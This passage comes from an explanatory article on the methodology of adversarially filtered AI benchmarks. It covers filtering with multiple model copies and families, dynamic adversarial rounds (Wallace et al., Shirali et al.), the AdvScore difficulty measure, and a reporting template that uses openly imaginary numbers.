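If a program picks one of these copies at random for each attempt, as in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, annotators gain little from a trick that works on only one copy. But each question is still kept because just one copy got it wrong, so a fresh copy would score about as well on these questions as on similar ones that a single fixed adversary got wrong. Random picking therefore doesn't filter out failures due to chance.

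Builders can remove those by sending every question to all the copies and keeping it only if every copy gets it wrong. By the earlier Beta-curve estimate for BERT, requiring five copies to fail instead of one would cut a fresh copy's score to about 5%, but annotators would have to write about 1.6 times as many questions.

There is little direct evidence for either approach in live collection. Adversarial NLI changed the model and its training data in the same round that it introduced random picking, so its results can't show what the picking contributed.

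### Several model families

Retrained copies share many weaknesses because they have the same architecture and training data, but models from other developers may not share them. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used five models from different families to build DeepBiasBench, a test of social bias in models that can read images. Each question comes with a picture of a person and asks something the picture can't settle, such as whether the person has difficulty learning new technology. The correct answer is always that there isn't enough information.

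A language model wrote these questions. The researchers trained it to prefer questions that drew a biased answer from at least three of the five target models over questions that drew none. A second language model then rewrote each question three times, using all five models' answers as feedback. The finished benchmark has 55,204 image-question pairs. It includes material from every stage, so the target models answer many of the questions correctly.

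The target models' average score fell from 82.5% on the starting questions to 57.5% on DeepBiasBench, a drop of 25.0 points. Eight open non-target models of roughly similar size dropped by an average of 22.5 points. Being a target seems to have lowered a model's score by only two or three additional points, though the drops varied widely within both groups. Li and colleagues take the targets' low scores as confirmation that the benchmark concentrates on the targets' failures, but the non-targets also include large commercial models, which would score higher anyway.

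A model's size may matter more than its family. In a separate experiment, questions developed against InternVL3-8B alone reduced its accuracy to 46.0% and that of a similarly small Qwen model to 31.1%, but a larger InternVL3 model still scored 78.4%. Five small models from different developers may therefore be a poor guide to the weaknesses of large ones. Building DeepBiasBench took about 600 GPU hours. Reviewers manually checked 500 samples in each of its three categories and approved 95.2% of them.

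In Li's simulations, a larger panel reduced what each member lost through its own vote. But larger random panels also contained more relatives of each member, and the extra loss from those relatives didn't shrink correspondingly. It stayed between 0.09 and 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU.

Using a panel of models from different families helps reduce dependence on one model. When Li replaced three of four related models with models from other families, the families that gained a place on the panel lost at most about a quarter of a point. No one has tested whether the resulting ranking is more accurate.

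### Why stricter filtering is not enough

Suppose annotators write 1,000 questions. Every copy of a model answers 600 of them correctly, and each copy has a 50% chance of getting each of another 200 right. All the copies fail 170 more because of a shared weakness. The answer key is wrong for the last 30, and no copy gives the answers it lists.

| Copies that must all fail | Even-chance questions kept | Shared weaknesses kept | Wrong keys kept | Fresh copy's score | Share with a wrong key |
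|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 170 | 30 | 17% | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 170 | 30 | 10% | 12% |
| 5 | 6 | 170 | 30 | 2% | 15% |

Using five copies removes nearly all the accidental failures, and adding more would change almost nothing. The fresh copy's low score is now accurate for this kind of model, but the benchmark still consists mostly of one architecture's weaknesses.

Adding other model families can remove some of those. But if the other models answered half of the 170 correctly, the 30 questions with wrong keys would make up about a quarter of the remaining questions. Builders who tighten the filter therefore also need to check the answer keys more carefully, ideally by having several people answer each question without seeing the key.

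### Testing the retained questions again

Builders can also leave the accidental failures in and measure them by testing retrained copies of the model on the final set or, if they can't retrain the model, by collecting new answers from it. If they publish how often the models failed each question, other researchers can separate the questions that nearly every copy fails from those that one copy failed by chance.

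The rate for a single question will be rough, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points after ten tests, but the average over 1,000 questions is much more accurate. Testing 1,000 questions ten times each requires 10,000 answers, which takes little compute for most models but a lot for one that works on each question for an hour.

If the builders delete the questions that the new copies answered, they need another set of copies for the final score. Reporting the same copies' scores on the remaining questions would repeat the original selection.

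Xu and colleagues retested problems this way after choosing ones that a model solved about half the time. They gave the model eight attempts at each of 10,999 mathematics problems, found 1,611 with a success rate between 25% and 75%, and kept the 1,163 closest to 50%. The average success rate was 52.2% in the first test and 55.2% over 128 new attempts.

The average barely moved because the selection had cut off both ends of the range. By luck, some problems had looked easier than they were and others harder, so the corrections mostly canceled out. The main effect was that fewer problems than expected were really near 50%. A benchmark made only of failures cuts off just one end, so nearly all of the correction raises scores.

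### Scoring models that took part

Even when tested on new answers, a model tends to rank lower on questions filtered with that model. The simplest remedy is to leave the models used for filtering out of the ranking or list them separately, as DeepBiasBench does. This choice can affect what readers conclude. The rank correlation between DeepBiasBench and its starting questions is 0.54 with the five target models and 0.30 without them. Removing any five of the 22 models can change the correlation, so this difference doesn't prove bias.

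Builders can measure the disadvantage better by comparing each adversary with outside models of similar strength, on both the filtered and the full set. Li did this for five of the eight models that had filtered MMLU-Pro. On the MMLU questions left after filtering, these five scored on average 1.68 points lower than the comparison predicted. Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points lower, while Yi-6B scored 1.06 points higher, so builders can't correct for the filter by adding the same number of points to every adversary's score.

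*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, describes a simpler way to check whether filtering favored the models used for it. It compares the average safety scores of 15 models from the five families used for filtering with those of three outside models on 2,345 questions. But one group may be safer than the other regardless of filtering, and three outside models are too few to rule that out. Comparing both groups on unfiltered questions as well would help separate that difference from the effect of filtering.

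Excluding every model related to an adversary can remove many of the models being compared. At least 84 of the 268 models in Li's MMLU data had either helped to filter MMLU-Pro or descended from a model that had. Marking their scores instead keeps the data and lets readers decide whether to count them.

Another option that Li describes is to choose questions using models from half of the developers and score only models from the other half. No model then helps choose the questions it is scored on, though a related model from another developer might. Ranking all the models would require two different question sets, so scores from the two halves wouldn't be directly comparable.

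### A matched set written without a model

Builders can ask the same annotators to write a second set of questions without a model, using the same passages, instructions and checks. This set, like any ordinary test set, covers skills that the adversarial questions leave out. It also helps show whether a new model that beats the adversary on the adversarial questions is better or only makes different mistakes.

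The builders should assign annotators to the two groups at random, as Kaushik's team did, so that differences between them don't affect the comparison. The extra set adds to the cost, and it can't replace the adversarial set because it will contain few rare failures.

### Updating the adversary between rounds

Annotators who face the same model for months can keep using the same tricks. If the builders retrain the model on each round's questions, those tricks should stop working, and annotators will have to find new ones.

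In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds of natural language inference. To make many rounds affordable, they used only ten paragraphs, from scientific, biographical, historical and narrative texts. Workers wrote hypotheses about these paragraphs under three conditions: with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa model, or with one that the researchers updated after every round. Each hypothesis had one of two labels, depending on whether the paragraph entailed it.

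Each condition had different workers, who wrote 550 hypotheses per round. Workers writing against a model saw its prediction after each hypothesis and earned a bonus if the prediction was wrong and other workers confirmed the label. The researchers kept every hypothesis with a confirmed label, including those the model got right. The experiment therefore measures the effect of writing against a model, not of keeping only its failures.

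For the test set, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same paragraphs without using a model. One hypothesis, which its paragraph contradicts, was that a piano makes sound because its keys vibrate when the pianist strikes them. Fifteen workers labeled each hypothesis, and the researchers removed 21 that nine or fewer labeled correctly. People scored 93.2% on the rest.

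For the first four rounds, RoBERTa did best when trained on the hypotheses written without a model. By round 20, it did best when trained on those written against the updated model, reaching 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than when trained on the hypotheses written without a model, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. Training on hypotheses written against the fixed model gave a result in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

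| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses with confirmed labels | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Test accuracy of ALBERT after training on the data | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

Workers wrote longer hypotheses with fewer surface cues when they were trying to fool a model. They fooled the fixed model at a fairly constant rate but fooled the updated one less and less often, even as their hypotheses for it became more complex. One of the last hypotheses to fool it was that Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, which a reader had to work out from the paragraph.

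ALBERT, a newer model that no worker had written examples against, also benefited. It scored 2.7 points higher with the updated model's data than with the ordinary data, about half of RoBERTa's gain of roughly 5.5 points. Some of the benefit may therefore have been specific to RoBERTa, although ALBERT also had less room to improve.

The extra hypotheses cost about twice as much each, but the ordinary data was no longer producing much improvement, so Wallace and colleagues considered the adversarial data better value. The benefit was limited to the ten paragraphs, and on HANS and MNLI all three versions of RoBERTa did about as well as the model they started from. The team ran each condition only once, so some of the difference could come from one group of workers being better than another.

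### A theory of repeated rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how much improvement such rounds can guarantee. Their mathematical model alternates between two steps.

1. Model builders train a classifier on the current dataset. It gets at most a share ε of that dataset wrong.
2. Annotators find the cases in the whole task that the classifier gets wrong. The next dataset is an equal mixture of the starting data and the errors from each round so far.

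The final answer is a majority vote of the classifiers from all rounds. If ε is zero, each new classifier correctly answers every question that any earlier one got wrong. Then no two classifiers are wrong on the same question, so a majority vote of three is always right.

When ε is above zero, the classifiers can share some mistakes. Suppose the starting data represent the whole task accurately.

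- The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of the task.
- Half of the second classifier's training data are the first one's errors, so it can fail at most 2ε of those. The two are both wrong on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of the task.
- A third of the third classifier's data comes from each earlier classifier's errors, so it can fail at most 3ε of either set. The second classifier may be wrong on up to 2ε of the task. The third therefore shares at most 3ε² with the first and 6ε² with the second.

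A majority vote of three classifiers is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε². If ε is 5%, this bound is 2.75%.

Further rounds can't guarantee much more. Shirali and colleagues proved that, however many rounds there are, the vote may still be wrong on ε²/8 of the task. In an example based on their proof, ε is 10% and each classifier is wrong on 5% of the task. Every classifier gets the same 0.25% of the task wrong, and the other 4.75% is new each time. The shared cases are only a twentieth of the errors in each round, so the next classifier can fail all of them and still be wrong on only 5% of its dataset, well within the limit. After 20 rounds, the vote gets the same 0.25% wrong as it did after three.

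Shirali and colleagues proposed a hierarchical design. The organizers run three rounds, combine the classifiers by vote, and ask annotators to find the combined vote's errors. They add these errors to the starting data, run three more rounds, and repeat the process once more. The final answer is a vote of the three votes. This design directs annotators toward mistakes that several classifiers share and reduces the error to the order of ε³.

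The hierarchical design takes nine rounds instead of three, and another level would take 27. The rounds must run one after another, because teams working at the same time might find the same errors. The improvement is also smaller than squaring the error again, which would have given ε⁴.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. If more than a fraction ε of the cases have random labels, no classifier can learn them, so annotators keep finding them as model errors. Shirali and colleagues showed that these cases can become a substantial part of the dataset, and that classifiers trained on it may then do worse on correctly labeled cases.

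The theory assumes unlimited data and annotators who find errors in exactly the right proportions. Except in the result on random labels, it also assumes a classifier that could get everything right. Real projects have none of these, which might make progress harder. But real annotators could also do better than the theory allows. If they noticed that the same cases failed every time and concentrated on those, the example above would no longer hold.

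To see whether stalling happens outside the worst case, the researchers simulated the process with small neural networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and SNLI sentence pairs. In place of annotators, a program gave more weight to examples that the latest network got wrong. They repeated the simulation 100 times on the photographs and 50 times on the sentence pairs. The vote's error leveled off above zero, even though they had kept only examples that a network of the same kind could classify correctly.

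Early overlap between the networks' errors predicted the final error better than early accuracy did. On the photographs, a measure of overlap after four rounds had a correlation of 0.46 with the final error, compared with 0.18 for the vote's error at the same point. On the sentences, the overlap after six rounds had a correlation of 0.68 with the final error. Organizers could therefore check for shared mistakes after a few rounds, before running many more.

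### How both results can be true

Wallace's RoBERTa kept improving long after round three. This is consistent with the theory, which shows only that progress can stall after three rounds. Even in the theory, the guaranteed error of 11ε² is far above the minimum of ε²/8. With ε at 5%, these are 2.75% and 0.03%.

The best RoBERTa was still wrong on 15.6% of the expert-written test. If ε were that large, the theory's minimum would be about 0.3%, so the experiment stayed far above it. Wallace and colleagues also had only a few hundred examples per round, so the extra data alone would have improved the model. The theory assumes unlimited data from the start, so it doesn't account for this improvement.

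The two studies also differ in that the theory is about a vote among all the classifiers, while the experiment tested a single model trained on all the data collected so far. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was leveling off. That would fit a limit like the one in the theory, but it could equally mean that there was little more useful data to collect from ten paragraphs.

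### Measuring difficulty against people

An adversarial benchmark becomes less useful as models improve, whichever models were used to build it. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score called AdvScore to track this. The score is high when skilled people answer a question correctly and skilled models don't.

AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together. The probability of a correct answer is

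1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))),

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ is how sharply the question separates high skill from low. The score for a question is

AdvScore = m(1 + b) / (1 + d).

Here m is the probability that a typical skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a typical skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the group's average. The bonus b is larger for questions that separate skill levels well, and for positive γ it simplifies to 1 − e^(−γ). The discount d measures how much the probability of a correct answer varies among the most skilled people, since high variation may be a sign that the question is ambiguous.

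For example, if a question has θ = 0 and γ = 2, a person with a skill of 1 has an 88% chance of answering it correctly, and a model with a skill of 0 has a 50% chance. The margin m is 0.38 and the bonus is 0.86, so AdvScore is 0.71 if the experts don't differ.

This handles wrong answer keys well, because skilled people would also be marked wrong and the question would have little or no margin. It handles ambiguous questions less well. The discount d can't exceed 0.5, so a question on which experts are completely split keeps at least two thirds of its score.

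| Dataset | Margin between people and models | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (trivia, new in this study) | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (trivia) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (true or false claims) | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step general knowledge) | −0.12 | −0.21 |

Sung and colleagues calculated scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they came out. TrickMe's score was the highest in 2020 but then fell sharply. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022, which means skilled models did better on them than skilled people did. AdvQA's score declined the least.

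The comparison probably favors AdvQA somewhat. Teams of trivia experts supplied many of its human answers, while crowdworkers supplied Bamboogle's, and better players widen the margin between humans and models. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so the human margin over current models on AdvQA may be much smaller or gone.

The main drawback is the number of human answers needed. AdvQA has only 182 questions but required 1,839 responses, about ten per question. The method is also of little use for exams like Humanity's Last Exam, where few people can answer questions outside their own specialty. Where enough people can answer, benchmark builders could use AdvScore to decide which questions to retire, without relying on one model's failures.

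### A reporting template

Li recommends that builders of filtered benchmarks name the filtering models and their families, state the exact filtering rule, including how it treats ties, and keep every model's result on every question. Anyone who publishes a comparison should state whether a model or its relatives took part in the filtering, and whether the scored answers are the same ones that decided which questions stayed. The template below, which uses an imaginary benchmark and imaginary numbers, adds the other remedies.

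| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Adversary models | A, B and C, from three developers, with exact versions and dates |
| Rule | Keep a question if all three models fail it, with one answer each at the provider's usual temperature |
| Collection | Annotators saw each model's answer and could revise; 4,000 attempts, of which 1,250 beat all three models |
| Human checks | Three people answered each question without seeing the key; 1,000 questions passed |
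| Remaining key errors | Experts disputed 9 of 200 sampled answers, or 4.5% (95% interval: about 2% to 8%) |
| Retest | Ten new answers per question from each adversary model; five retrained copies of C |
| Matched set | 1,000 questions by randomly assigned annotators with no model |
| Released data | All 4,000 attempts, every model's answers, and a failure rate for each retained question |

The builders then report scores on both sets, with each model's connection to the filter.

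| Model | Connection to the filter | Adversarial set | Matched set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adversary | 14% | 78% |
| A's successor | Relative of an adversary | 30% | 84% |
| C | Adversary | 9% | 71% |
| C, retrained copies | Same training data, new seeds | 17% | 71% |
| D | None | 24% | 77% |
| People | None | 88% | 93% |

Model A got every question wrong during filtering, so its 14% comes entirely from new answers. Its successor's 30% on the adversarial set is therefore a gain of 16 points, not 30, and some of that gain may come from a new training run rather than better methods. C's retrained copies scored 8 points higher than C without any improvement in training, which gives an idea of how much. The successor's 6-point gain on the matched set is better evidence of general progress. D scores 10 points higher than A on the adversarial set but one point lower on the matched set, so the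 builders shouldn't rank D above A on the adversarial score alone.
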